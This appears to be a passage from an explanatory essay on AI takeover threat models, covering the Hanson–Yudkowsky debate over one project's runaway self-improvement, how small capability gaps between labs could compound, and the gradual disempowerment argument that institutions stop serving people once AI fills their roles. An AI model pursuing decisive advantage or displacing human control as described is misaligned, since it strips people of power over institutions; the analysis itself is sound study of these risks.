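An agent with all these advantages gains most from them if nobody else has them. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that it plans to keep them secret and then take over one industry after another. He doubted that sensible investors would believe the plan, because a firm that works alone misses out on the improvements it could get by trading with others. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory built early versions of the computer mouse and of linked documents partly to make itself better at building tools, but the ideas spread and other people made the fortunes from them.

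Yudkowsky replied that an AI system's improvements act on the system that makes them, which was hardly true of the computer mouse. He also doubted that AI systems of different designs could easily trade parts of their minds. If *k* is above 1 for one project and just below 1 for its rivals, a small initial difference could become decisive before the projects traded anything.

So far the leading companies have stayed close together on public measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from a site where people choose between models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the Elo formula, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means people would prefer its answer 53% of the time. This looks like the world Hanson describes, but the ratings measure which answers people prefer, not skill at AI research, and they cover only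 released models. METR found that Anthropic had three internal models better than anything the public had seen.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, partly because they withheld "a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, rivals could copy the methods once they knew them, as Hanson would expect, but the company is keeping them to itself, as UberTool would.

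When AI progress is faster, the same delay leaves a rival further behind in capability. Suppose a rival is always three months behind the leader. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill between companies could open into large gaps in power. Hanson could answer that copying would speed up as well, since the rival's own AI systems would help it work out what the leader had done. But those systems couldn't build the rival a data centre faster than suppliers could deliver the parts.

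An AI project could also get ahead of all the others without being able to defeat everyone else. Its systems would still depend on electricity, courts and customers that other people control, and several smaller rivals could act together against the project.

### Handing over power without a contest

Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that it matters who wins. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever pulled ahead or tried to take anything. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want.

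Each step can make sense for whoever takes it. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that replaces them. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated firms has less to fear from a strike, and those firms can fund lobbying for laws that favor them. A minister who follows her AI adviser may do better than one who doesn't. Anyone who refuses falls behind, so stopping would take an agreement among many companies or countries.

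On this account, AI systems only need to be good and cheap enough for people to prefer them, in one job after another. Whether they would win a struggle makes little difference. An advantage in economic productivity would be enough, even without skill at hacking or strategy.

People may keep more control through votes and property than the argument implies. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments treat them generously because they vote. Shareholders can replace a company's management without working there. People could also use their own AI systems to look after their interests. But pensioners' votes count because officials, police and soldiers accept election results, and AI systems could take over those jobs too.
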